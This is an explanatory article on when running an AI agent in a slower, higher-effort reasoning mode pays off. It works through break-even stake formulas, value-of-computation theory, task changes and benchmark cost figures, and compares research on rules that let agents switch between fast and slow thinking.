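A developer who runs an agent in slow mode usually pays for more tokens and waits longer, but the agent is more likely to succeed on most kinds of task. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the value of a success, the harm a failure would do, and the chance that the task changes before the agent finishes.

### A rule for choosing a mode

Suppose a success is worth V dollars, a failure causes a loss of L dollars, and an attempt succeeds with probability p. The expected payoff of the attempt is

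payoff = p × V − (1 − p) × L − token cost − cost of delay

Subtracting the fast mode's payoff from the slow mode's shows that slow mode is the better choice if

gain in probability of success × (V + L) > extra token cost + extra cost of delay

V + L is the stake, the difference between how well off the developer is after a success and after a failure. Slow mode pays once the stake exceeds a break-even value:

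break-even stake = (extra token cost + extra cost of delay) ÷ gain in probability of success

Suppose slow mode raises a coding agent's success rate from 70% to 80%, but each task costs $0.50 more and takes three minutes longer, while an engineer waits at a cost of $1 a minute. The total extra cost is $3.50, so slow mode breaks even when a failure costs $3.50 ÷ 0.1 = $35. If a failure costs the engineer an hour's work, or $60, slow mode is worth it. If the agent runs overnight and nobody is waiting, slow mode breaks even when a failure costs $5.

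Zellinger and Thomson (2025) use almost the same rule in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*. They call the stake the "price of error", the most a user would pay to avoid one wrong answer. They applied the rule to compare three reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B) with three others (GPT-4.1 and two Llama models) on 500 of the hardest questions in the MATH benchmark. The reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to 10 times as long.

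Ignoring delay, the reasoning models were the better choice once an error cost more than $0.20, according to the main analysis, or $0.01, according to the abstract. Even the higher figure is tiny. If a person has to spend five minutes redoing the work, an error costs $0.20 at a wage of only $2.40 an hour. Delay mattered much more than the cost of tokens. When the researchers also charged for waiting, at up to $5 a minute, reasoning models were generally the better choice only if an error cost more than about $10. At $10 a minute, the threshold was $100.

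Zellinger and Thomson conclude that developers automating meaningful work should usually choose the most powerful model, because errors cost far more than computation. But even the reasoning models they tested cost at most about $0.10 per question. An agent's task can now cost several dollars, so their conclusion may not hold for agents.

The stake is often the hardest number to estimate. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson start with an average malpractice payout of about $500,000. They estimate that a doctor faces one claim per 100,000 diagnoses, that two-thirds of claims involve a real error, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The expected payout per error is then

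$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ (1/100) ≈ $333

This covers only what a lawsuit would cost the doctor or hospital. It leaves out the harm to patients, most of whom never sue, so it greatly understates what is at stake.

### The value of computation

The idea that thinking should be worth the effort is much older than language models. In 1966, Ronald Howard worked out how much a decision-maker should pay for information. Two years later, James Matheson and I. J. Good separately applied similar reasoning to computation. Good proposed using it to decide which moves a chess program should examine.

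Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, define the expected value of computation as the improvement it brings to the decision minus its cost, including the cost of delay. Their example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program has to advise whether to put her on a ventilator. Using one unnecessarily could lead to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia, but if she needs one and doesn't get it, her heart may stop.

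The program should recommend the ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold. It can refine its estimate by computing for longer, but this helps only if the estimate might cross the threshold, because otherwise the advice stays the same. And if the patient is in respiratory failure, treatment helps less the longer the program takes.

In the notation of *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), which applies the theory to language models, the value of a computation is

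expected value of the best action afterward − expected value of the best action now − cost of the computation

The agent should stop thinking and act when no further computation has a positive value. The rule for choosing a mode averages this test over many tasks, for a developer who has to pick one setting for all of them in advance.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves that the expected number of computations an ideal agent performs is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If knowing the best action for certain would be worth $2 more than acting now, and each block of thinking costs $0.05, the agent will think for at most 40 blocks on average. It may occasionally think for much longer, because new evidence can keep leaving the options about equally good.

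They also show that an agent that looks only one computation ahead tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes several computations. Developers can make a similar mistake by testing only the next effort level up. High effort may still be worth its cost even if medium effort does no better than low.

This theory often treats delay as a simple penalty. Lin (2015) points out in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* that the world may also change while an agent plans. A drone, for example, must use energy to hold its position while it plans, or it will drift.

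### Cost per success leaves out the harm of failures

A common way to compare models is by cost per success, the average cost of an attempt divided by its probability of success. If attempts are independent, this is the expected cost of one correct result, because an agent that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) developed this measure from the economics of production.

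The cost per correct answer shows when reasoning is a waste of money. On two-digit addition, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as the small model Llama-3.1-8B. But on AIME, a math competition, the expected cost of a correct answer was $14.01 with GPT-4o and $2.03 with the reasoning model o3-mini. Erol and colleagues calculated these costs assuming that a human expert was available for any problem the model couldn't solve more cheaply.

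But cost per success ignores any loss from a failure beyond the money spent on the attempt. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time in fast mode, at $0.10 per attempt, and 65% of the time in slow mode, at $0.30. Each success costs $0.20 in fast mode and about $0.46 in slow mode, so fast mode looks more than twice as good. If a success is worth $10 more than a failure, however, slow mode's extra 15 percentage points are worth $1.50 per task and cost only $0.20 more.

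The measure is appropriate when failures are harmless and easy to recognize, the task can be retried, and nobody minds waiting. It would suit a program that searches for a mathematical proof and has a reliable proof checker, but not an agent that sends emails, because a bad email can't be taken back.

Zellinger and Thomson also object that repeated attempts at the same question may not produce a correct answer, even if the model does well on average. Suppose a model always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest. From its average success rate, we would expect two attempts per success, but a second attempt never helps. The objection applies to costs calculated from a benchmark's average. Erol and colleagues define their cost separately for each problem, so it is infinite for a problem the model can't solve.

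### Adding the chance of change

The rule needs the probability of success under real conditions, which include changes. Let a be static success, r retention and q the chance that a change strikes before the agent finishes. The agent succeeds with probability a if nothing changes and a × r if something does, so its overall success rate is

a × (1 − q) + a × r × q = a × (1 − q × (1 − r))

If both modes have the same r and q, task changes multiply both success rates, and therefore the slow mode's lead, by the same factor. When half of all tasks change and both modes retain 60% of their successes on those tasks, that factor is 0.8, so a 15-point lead becomes 12 points.

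But q will usually differ between the modes, because a task that takes longer is more likely to change before it ends. If changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per minute and the task takes T minutes, the chance of at least one is

q = 1 − exp(−λT)

The next table adds times and changes to the invented agent. A change arrives every ten minutes on average, so λ is 0.1.

| Constructed example | Fast mode | Slow mode |
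|---|---|---|
| Success when nothing changes | 50% | 65% |
| Retention | 60% | 60% |
| Time per task | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Chance of a change | 9.5% | 39.3% |
| Overall success | 48.1% | 54.8% |

The slow mode's lead falls from 15 points to about 7. Since it costs $0.20 more, the break-even stake rises from $1.33 ($0.20 ÷ 0.15) to about $3 ($0.20 ÷ 0.067). Nearly all of the drop in the lead comes from the slow mode's longer running time. If it also took one minute, it would still lead by more than 14 points.

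Charging for delay raises the break-even stake further, to about $9 if each minute costs $0.10. At that rate, the four extra minutes cost $0.40, twice as much as the extra tokens.

The formula treats several changes like one, which overstates the slow mode's advantage when the environment changes often. If the agent must survive each change separately, with a 60% chance each time, overall success is a × exp(−λT(1 − r)). The slow mode's lead is then about 5 points, and the break-even stake is $3.86.

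### When slow thinking is worth more under change

Equal retention is only an assumption, so the next table varies the slow mode's retention and keeps the rest of the example the same, including the fast mode's 60% retention.

| Slow mode's retention | Slow mode's success | Lead over fast mode | Break-even stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 49.7% | 1.6 points | $12.84 |
| 60% | 54.8% | 6.7 points | $3.00 |
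| 70% | 57.3% | 9.2 points | $2.17 |
| 80% | 59.9% | 11.8 points | $1.70 |
| 90% | 62.4% | 14.3 points | $1.39 |
| 100% | 65.0% | 16.9 points | $1.18 |

Slow thinking is much more worthwhile when it retains more of its successes after the task changes. But the slow mode has to retain about 93% of them before its lead over the fast mode exceeds the 15 points it has when nothing changes. If the slow mode took no longer than the fast one, 69% would be enough.

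In general, slow thinking is worth more under change if it loses fewer successes to change than fast thinking does, which means that

q × a × (1 − r) is smaller for slow mode than for fast mode

The slow mode is at a disadvantage here because it has more successes to lose and usually runs longer. On Gaia2, GPT-5's ratio of Adaptability to Execution scores stayed near 0.6 at every effort level, which gives no reason to expect retention high enough to make up for both. Without test results for the actual agent, it is reasonable to start by assuming that retention is equal in both modes.

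Low retention can make slow mode the worse choice even if its tokens are free. In the example, this happens when both modes retain less than 28%. Retention that low is realistic, since GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in *SWE-Shift* with a change was 27% of its rate without one.

### What higher effort costs in practice

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out in September, every effort level was on the frontier of score against cost, meaning that no other model offered a better score for less money. The table gives the company's later figures for GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, which combines benchmarks in coding, science, office work and general knowledge.

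| Effort | Score | Minutes per task | Seconds before the answer begins | Output tokens for the whole index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 3 | 10.3 million |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 6 | 18.2 million |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 37 | 25.6 million |
| Xhigh | 55 | 9.4 | 97 | 32.3 million |
| Max | 57 | 19.2 | 200 | 54.3 million |

Raising reasoning effort from low to medium brings the largest gain in accuracy, adding nine points and three and a half minutes. Going from xhigh to max adds only two points and takes almost ten minutes more. Xhigh scores no better than high.

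By the same company's figures, the average task cost $1.42 at low effort and $6.24 at max, at OpenAI's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The index isn't a success rate, but treating each point as one percentage point of success gives a rough estimate of how much a success must be worth to justify max effort. Max scores 14 points higher than low and costs $4.82 more in tokens, so it would break even if a success were worth about $34. If someone whose time costs $30 an hour has to wait, the 16 extra minutes add about $8 and raise the break-even value to $92.

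Higher effort can also lower the total cost of a job. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which an agent must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores and total costs for two ways of running the model. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests.

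| Effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In both setups, max effort scored higher than no reasoning and cost less, probably because a model that thinks more makes fewer wasted moves and so reads its history fewer times. In that case there is no trade-off, unless the thinking takes too long. But scores didn't rise steadily with effort. With notes only, low effort scored half as much as no reasoning.

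Froger and colleagues found the same kind of savings on Gaia2. The thinking versions of Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B wrote more tokens per step than the non-thinking versions but took fewer steps, and they cost less per completed task. The finding covers only two pairs of models, at September 2025 prices.

Froger and colleagues also counted how many tasks each model completed at different budgets per task. No model completed the most tasks at every budget, and for every model, raising the budget beyond some point added almost no completed tasks.

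### Other ways to spend the same money

Even if slow mode beats fast mode, several fast attempts might beat one slow attempt. In the invented example, three fast attempts cost the same as one slow one. If the attempts are independent and the developer has a reliable test for success, then when nothing changes, two fast attempts produce at least one success 75% of the time and three do so 87.5% of the time, compared with 65% for one slow attempt.

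Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. But to match the slow mode, the second attempt needs to solve only 30% of the tasks that the first one failed, or 13% in the version with changes. A second attempt also starts from fresh observations, which helps if the first failed because something changed.

With a reliable test, the developer can also try fast mode first and use slow mode only for the failures. This costs $0.10 + 0.5 × $0.30 = $0.25 on average, less than the $0.30 for always using slow mode, and succeeds at least as often if the failed attempts do no damage. Trying fast mode first is cheaper whenever its cost per success is lower than slow mode's cost per attempt.

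The result can change if the system is poor at detecting which questions need extended reasoning. Zellinger and Thomson tested a similar arrangement, in which a non-reasoning model answers first, judges how likely it is to be right, and passes doubtful questions to a reasoning model. Ignoring delay, using the reasoning model alone was generally better once an error cost more than $0.10. The exception was when Llama 3.1 405B answered first. On its own, it did worse than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, but it was much better at recognizing its mistakes. Combined with the reasoning model, it beat the reasoning model alone in most scenarios, even when an error cost as much as $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B also graded the final answers, which may have biased the results slightly in its favor.

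Without a test, the developer can have the model vote, by taking the most common answer from several attempts. Erol and colleagues found that three or four votes brought no economic gain on any of their six benchmarks. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, explain why the benefit of voting runs out. If ρ is the correlation between attempts, n attempts are worth only

n ÷ (1 + ρ × (n − 1))

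independent ones. With a correlation of 0.25, five attempts are worth 2.5 independent ones, and no number of attempts is ever worth more than four. Voting also makes things worse if the model's most likely answer is wrong, because more votes make that answer more certain to win.

Having copies of a model debate a question seems to be a worse use of tokens than having them vote. Nguyen and colleagues gave each copy a fixed token limit that covered both reading and reasoning. Across five open models and four reasoning tasks, simple voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 comparisons. Debate did worst when the limit was tight, because messages from the other copies left too few tokens to finish the reasoning.

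A stronger model in fast mode may also be better than a weaker one in slow mode. On Gaia2, Claude 4 Sonnet without thinking averaged 34.8% across all task groups, while Qwen3-235B with thinking averaged 15.7%. GPT-5 at low effort scored 34.6%, nearly the same as Claude. Claude cost about three times as much as GPT-5 but ran much faster, so the choice between those two depends almost entirely on how much the delay matters.

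A stronger model can improve results even when it does only part of the job. In another Gaia2 test, a main agent gave instructions to helper agents that operated the apps. With Llama 4 Maverick in both roles, the system completed 8.5% of tasks. Using Claude in either role raised this to between 16% and 18%, and using it in both raised it to 29.3%.

Improving the software around a model can raise accuracy more than maximum reasoning effort does, and at a lower cost. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with no reasoning effort when the software preserved its reasoning state, compared with 62.7% at max effort when the software kept only notes. The higher-scoring setup also cost less. It therefore makes sense to fix software problems such as lost reasoning state before paying for more reasoning effort.

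Extra observations are especially useful when tasks change. Suppose that, in the invented example, a final check of the current facts costs $0.02 and raises retention from 60% to 90%. The check raises the slow agent's success rate by 7.7 points, which covers its cost at a stake of $0.26. It raises the fast agent's by only 1.4 points, because few tasks change within a minute, so the stake must be $1.40 to cover the cost. Adding the check to slow mode also lowers the stake at which it breaks even with plain fast mode from $3 to about $1.53.

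The improvement in retention is made up, but checks can have large effects. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues described earlier, telling agents to read back the stored result increased their success rate by a factor of roughly two or more. Observations take up room in the context, as messages from other copies do, but they can contain facts the model can't learn any other way.

### Falling prices and the cost of waiting

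The cost of a given result has fallen quickly. Erol and colleagues calculated the lowest expected cost of a correct answer from any available model or a human expert. Between May 2024 and February 2025, this cost halved about every 2.6 months on MATH500 and every 7.1 months on AIME. New models caused most of the fall. Without the reasoning models among them, solving AIME problems would have cost about five times as much.

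Prices per token don't always fall, and cost per task is a better guide than the price list. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, GPT-6 Astra launched at $10 and $50 per million input and output tokens, 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol ($4 and $20). It used fewer tokens than Sol for similar performance, but not enough to offset the higher price. Artificial Analysis found that it matched Claude Fable 5.1's score at about 40% of the cost per task. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November at $8 and $40, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that it does better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

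Cheaper tokens lower the break-even stake, but they don't reduce the cost of delay, which then makes up more of the cost of thinking. In the invented example with delay at $0.10 a minute, the break-even stake is about $9. If tokens became 90% cheaper, the extra token cost would fall from $0.20 to $0.02, but the break-even stake would fall only to about $6.30. Even with free tokens it would be $6, because the slow agent would still keep somebody waiting and encounter more changes to the task.

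Developers can already buy speed separately. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists several levels of service for the same model:

| Service | Price compared with standard |
|---|---|
| Batch processing | 50% |
| Finished within eight hours | 60% |
| Finished within two hours | 70% |
| Standard | 100% |
| Fast | 200% |
| Ultrafast, until 28 February 2027 | 300% |
| Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | 600% |

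A developer who can wait up to eight hours saves $0.40 on a task that costs $1 at the standard price, so an overnight job with a stable task can use slow mode. For a task that may change at any moment, the faster services can be worth their high prices because fewer changes arrive while the agent works. Suppose the fast service halves the slow agent's time in the invented example from 5 minutes to 2.5 and doubles its cost from $0.30 to $0.60. The agent's success rate rises from 54.8% to 59.2%. Even if nobody minds waiting, the faster service is worth buying once the stake exceeds about $6.70.

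## Can an agent judge for itself when to think longer?

The decision rule in the last section picks one mode for a whole task. But most tasks mix easy and hard steps, so an agent that could tell them apart would need slow thinking only on the hard ones. Mia and Amini (2026), in *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, argue that agents need to adjust their reasoning as a task's demands change. Researchers have tried four kinds of rule for switching between fast and slow thinking.

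| Switching rule | The agent thinks longer when | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed triggers | A listed event occurs, such as an invalid action | Events that software can detect |
| The fast model's uncertainty | The fast model gives its chosen action a low probability | Probabilities that separate right actions from wrong ones |
| A separate selector | A small trained model predicts that thinking will pay | Training runs with more and less thinking |
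| A model that chooses for itself | The model starts its own reasoning instead of skipping it | Further training of the model |

### Fixed triggers

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SWIFTSAGE*, built an early agent of this kind for ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. The fast part, Swift, is a small model trained to imitate correct solutions. The slow part, Sage, prompts GPT-4 to plan subgoals, look for mistakes and write out a series of about five actions. Swift acts until one of four things happens:

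- Five steps pass without any gain in score.
- Swift proposes an action that the simulation doesn't allow.
- Swift is about to make a critical decision, such as giving the final answer.
- The result of an action suggests that something has gone wrong.

Sage then takes over until the agent has carried out the planned actions. If a stove is broken, for example, Swift alone tends to keep trying to turn it on, while Sage can look for another source of heat.

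SwiftSage averaged 84.7 points out of 100, compared with 49.2 for Swift alone. ReAct, which calls GPT-4 before every action, scored 36.4 and used 1,971 tokens per action, compared with SwiftSage's 757. However, ReAct had no model trained on solved tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the switching rule. Most real agents also don't receive a running score, and without one these triggers could easily miss a failure that looks like a success, such as the calendar request described earlier that created an event without participants.

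Where a good test exists, failing it is a more dependable trigger for longer reasoning. Sun and colleagues ran agents at their lowest effort and repeated the task at the highest only if an external check failed. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate to 88.6%, from 83.0% when it always ran at the highest effort, and cut its cost by 17.4%. All eight models succeeded more often, as expected, since the agent gets a second attempt. Costs fell for four of them and rose for the rest. On the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, the median saving was 15.5%.

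### The fast model's own uncertainty

A model's token probabilities can trigger slow thinking before anything has failed. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, had a small model choose each action but passed the decision to a larger model when the small one was too uncertain. For an action of L tokens, their most successful measure was

uncertainty = −(sum of the tokens' log probabilities) ÷ L

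If every token had a probability of 0.9, the uncertainty would be about 0.11, and at 0.5 it would be about 0.69. The researchers set the threshold so that the agent would call the large model about five times per run. They also tested an agent that made these calls at random. The table shows success rates with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one.

| Agent | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Grid puzzles (MiniGrid) |
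|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| Large model called at random | 77.0% | 93.0% |
| Large model called when the small one is uncertain | 80.8% | 95.0% |
| Large model alone | 78.3% | 99.0% |

The paper's main finding, that an agent can match the large model by deferring about 15% of its decisions to it, holds on ALFWorld. On MiniGrid, the pair fell four points short of GPT-5.2 but matched a weaker large model, Qwen3-235B. Deferring decisions at random also produced most of the gain in both environments, so much of the benefit came from giving a stronger model some of the decisions, regardless of which ones.

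The savings are clearer. With Qwen3-480B as the large model, the pair succeeded on 79.0% of the ALFWorld tasks for $15.39 in total, while the large model alone succeeded on 79.3% for $52.44.

An agent can also become uncertain too late. On ALFWorld, the calls clustered toward the end of the runs, when the small model had often already followed a failing plan for many steps.

### A reasoner on call in a live game

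Those environments wait while the agent thinks, but *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tested switching in the shooting game Doom, which kept running. Every half second of game time, a small model called Laya chooses a command, such as attacking, collecting an item, opening a door or exploring. A slower model, Qwen3.6-35B, starts to reason only when a gate triggers it, and Laya keeps playing in the meantime. (AgileThinker, described earlier, keeps its slow model running all the time.) The command the slower model chooses then overrides Laya's choices for a while.

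Any of five signals can open the gate.

| Signal | Condition |
|---|---|
| Unsure | Laya's top probability is below a threshold three times in a row |
| Stuck | The player has hardly moved for 5 seconds and sees no enemy |
| Blocked | The game could not carry out three of the last six commands |
| Loop | At least 80% of the decisions in the last 15 seconds were the same |
| Novelty | The player has reached no new part of the map for 15 seconds |

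Bailo first tested the uncertainty signal without time pressure, on 600 game situations whose correct answers came from a rule-based program. One version of Laya chose the right command 56% of the time. Passing the 30% of decisions it was least confident about to the reasoner raised this to 75%, while passing the same number at random gave about 60%. The reasoner alone scored 69%.

Two other fast models, Kev 9B and Strands Decider, were slightly more accurate than Laya but gained nothing over random deferral. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Bailo measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Laya scored 0.89, and the other two about 0.6. A developer should therefore choose a fast model partly for how well its confidence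 separates right answers from wrong ones.

These figures are inflated because Bailo picked Laya and the 30% rate using the same questions that produced the figures. Choosing them on half of the games and testing on the rest reduced the gain over random deferral from 15 points to 13. When the answer options also came in random order, the gain was 8 points.

Bailo then played three games of three minutes with each setup, mostly with another version of Laya. In the "lasting plan" setups, the reasoner also received some basic knowledge of Doom, and a plan could last up to 45 seconds.

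| Setup | Map squares visited | Doors opened | Deaths | Times the gate led to a plan | Decisions under a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya alone | 77 | 5.3 | 0.7 | None | None |
| Short plans, all five signals | 61 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 14.3 | 7% |
| Lasting plans, "unsure" signal only | 66 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 28% |
| Lasting plans, the other four signals | 83 | 8.7 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 18% |
| Lasting plans, all five signals | 83 | 8.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 26% |
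| The same without the game image | 64 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 18% |
| The same without the basic knowledge | 69 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 11% |
| All five signals, fixed command to explore | 83 | 9.7 | 2.7 | 14.0 | 77% |

No setup reached the exit in any game. The last row is the most informative because it keeps the gate but replaces the reasoner with a fixed instruction to explore. The agent covered as much of the map with this instruction as with the reasoner's plans, so most of the improvement in exploration seems to have come from sticking to one plan. The agent died about twice as often without the reasoner, so the reasoning may have helped it survive, but three games per setup are too few to be sure.

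Delay was part of the problem. With lasting plans and the basic knowledge, the reasoner was busy for 38% to 70% of the game. By the time a plan took effect, the image it was based on was typically 9 to 29 seconds old.

The gate had triggered the reasoner at a sensible moment, but the reasoner also lacked a crucial fact, because the description of the game didn't specify whether the door was locked. In the three main setups with lasting plans, all 25 failed plans stopped at a closed door, and the game's report included a suggestion to open it. In 17 of these cases, the reasoner decided that the door needed a key, which the agent could have checked by trying the door.

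### A separate selector

A selector can learn from experience when longer thinking helps. In *ARES*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict the lowest reasoning effort each step needs. This cut reasoning tokens by up to 52.7% compared with using high effort at every step, with little drop in task success.

But a step can look successful and still cause trouble later. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PORA*, therefore measured the effect of thinking on the rest of the task. They saved an agent's state partway through a task and continued from it twice, once with a short allowance for thinking at the next step and once with a long one. From pairs of finished runs, a small network learned to predict two effects of the long allowance: the gain in final quality, Q, and the proportional saving in later processing, G. The agent takes the long allowance if

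Q + 0.05 × G − budget pressure ≥ 0

Budget pressure is higher when long thinking now would leave too little of the budget for later steps. The formula is a version of the value-of-computation test described earlier.

PORA solved 93 of 126 programming problems, compared with 92 for always thinking long and 86 for always thinking short. PORA used half as many tokens as always thinking long. On one memory test it clearly beat both fixed settings, but on another, always thinking long did better (83.9% against 81.3%). The selectors for the memory tests each learned from at most two dozen pairs, so more data might improve them.

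### One model that chooses its own depth

The simplest approach is to ask the model how much effort a task needs. Sun and colleagues let models choose an effort level from the task description, but this had no consistent advantage over assigning levels at random.

Training a model to choose may work better. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to decide whether to think and for how long. A correct answer earns a basic reward plus a bonus. An answer without thinking gets the full bonus, while thinking multiplies the bonus by

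exp(−0.9 × s × t)

where s is the share of attempts in which a reference model solved the problem and t is the number of tokens relative to that model's average. If the model thinks for the average length, it keeps 41% of the bonus on a problem that the reference model always solves, but 91% on one that it solves a tenth of the time. The model therefore has more reason to save tokens on easy problems.

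On AIME24, the share of problems solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 46% to 56%, and token use fell by 27.9%. On the easier GSM-Plus, the score rose from 79.4% to 85.7%, but token use also rose, from 590 to 1,052. Some of the accuracy gain probably came from extra training on mathematics. DeepScaleR-Preview, another model trained on the same problems without this bonus, scored 58% on AIME24 with fewer tokens than When2Think. The tests used single questions, so the model never had to reconsider its choice during a task.

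Some control is possible without training. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, adjusted a model's internal activations to speed up easy passages of reasoning and slow down hard ones. Accuracy rose by 1.3% on average and token use fell by 8.6%, again on single questions.

Agents face the choice of how long to think at every step, and *Think Fast and Slow* (2026) trains an agent to choose among several depths of thought each time. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe that one piece of reasoning can support several later actions. They took successful runs and removed the reasoning from one turn at a time, leaving it out if the recorded actions at that turn and afterward remained about as likely. They then trained the model to skip reasoning of this kind. Compared with ordinary training, reasoning tokens fell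 by 32% to 80% on four benchmarks, while success stayed about the same.

### Do stronger models think where it matters?

In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined how recent models distribute their thinking without an added switching rule. Agents attempted 125 visual puzzles by clicking and dragging on a web page, for example to move a sofa around a corner. Raising effort from the lowest to the highest level increased Claude Sonnet 5.5's success rate from 29.6% to 74.4%, GPT-6 Sol's from 28.8% to 52.8% and GPT-6 Astra's from 67.2% to 83.2%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate stayed between 29.6% and 33.6% at every level.

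However, across ten models run mostly at medium effort, those that thought more tended to solve fewer of the puzzles (a correlation of −0.75). Astra used 319 thinking tokens per attempt and solved 74.1%, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved 32.0%.

Like the similar correlation in *CLASHarness*, this correlation doesn't show that thinking hurts, because the models differ in other ways. Suppose one model solves 70% of puzzles with 300 tokens of thinking and 80% with 1,000, while a weaker one solves 30% with 20,000 and 35% with 40,000. More thinking helps each model, but the model that thinks more still does worse. Failure can also cause longer thinking, since an agent that makes a wrong move may need many more steps and think at each one.

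The stronger models also concentrated their thinking on harder puzzles. Astra used 2.3 times as many thinking tokens on the hardest quarter of the puzzles as on the easiest, and Claude Opus 5.5 used 1.8 times as many. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the ratio was at most 1.07. Across the ten models, this ratio correlated with success (r = 0.82).

That correlation doesn't prove that better allocation causes success either. A weak model may struggle with puzzles that most models find easy, so it has reason to think at length about all of them. At medium effort, Sonnet 5.5 barely varied its thinking with puzzle difficulty, yet it gained the most from higher effort.

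### When the agent is confident and wrong

The switching rules have a more basic problem with hidden changes, which don't alter the agent's context until the agent looks again. If the restaurant for the Friday dinner starts closing earlier, the agent still assigns the same probability, perhaps 98%, to booking the 8 p.m. table, so a rule that triggers longer reasoning below 65% has no effect.

A stricter threshold wouldn't solve this, because the gate would open just as often when the hours were still correct. If nothing in the context hints at the change, no signal computed from that context can detect it better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5).

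The same limit applies to trained selectors and to models that choose for themselves. PORA's selector uses signs such as failed tool calls, missing evidence and unfinished work, but a hidden change may not produce any of them. Cheng and colleagues' method teaches a model to skip reasoning when its earlier reasoning still supports the next action. After a hidden change, the earlier reasoning may still seem to support that action, so the agent could keep following its old plan.

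A selector could learn that some facts go out of date quickly, and that an hour-old list of free tables should be checked again. But it would need training on tasks that change. Yang and colleagues, Yan and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues used benchmarks whose tasks don't change partway through, so their results don't show whether adaptive effort helps with such changes.

Even when an agent does decide to think longer, it may not correct a false belief. Ding and colleagues studied 293 failed attempts by three open models that think at length. In 89.4% of them, the model questioned its main wrong belief at least once, but it gave the belief up in only 7.5%. When a model did switch to the correct belief, the reason was almost always that the screen showed the puzzle could no longer be solved. These figures leave out successful attempts, in which reasoning may have corrected mistakes in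 time. Still, they suggest that a new observation is often more useful to an agent than longer reasoning.

### Scheduled checks and change alerts

An agent can get new observations by checking on a schedule or by receiving alerts from outside.

| | Scheduled check | Change alert |
|---|---|---|
| Cost when nothing changes | The agent pays for every check | Little or nothing for the agent |
| Delay before the agent learns of a change | Up to the time between checks | Short, if the sender reports promptly |
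| Changes it can miss | Changes to facts the agent doesn't recheck | Changes that nobody reports |
| What it needs | Access to current information | A service that detects and reports changes |

How often to check depends on how fast the world changes. Suppose a check costs c, changes arrive at an average rate of λ per minute, and each minute of working from outdated facts costs h. If the agent checks every T minutes and changes are fairly rare, a change goes unnoticed for T ÷ 2 minutes on average. The cost per minute is then about

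c ÷ T + λ × h × T ÷ 2

which is lowest when

T = √(2c ÷ (λ × h))

If a check costs $0.02, the task changes every ten minutes on average, and each unnoticed change loses $0.10 per minute, the agent should check every two minutes. If the main danger is a single action that it can't undo, such as paying a deposit, it should check just before that action instead.

Alerts are better for rare but urgent changes, if a service can detect them. Developers can also build their own alerts. Bailo describes DoReMi, a robot system in which a separate model checks for violated constraints and triggers replanning when it detects one.

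An alert should include what has changed. The update notice that Xu and colleagues tested barely helped, but agents on LiveGeo did much better when they received the actual updates.

After either trigger, the agent can compare the new facts with its plan in fast mode and think longer only if they conflict. Suppose thinking longer adds $0.10 to a step, a check costs $0.02, and one check in ten reveals a conflict. Checking at every step and thinking longer only after a conflict would add an average of $0.03 per step, compared with $0.10 for thinking longer at every step.
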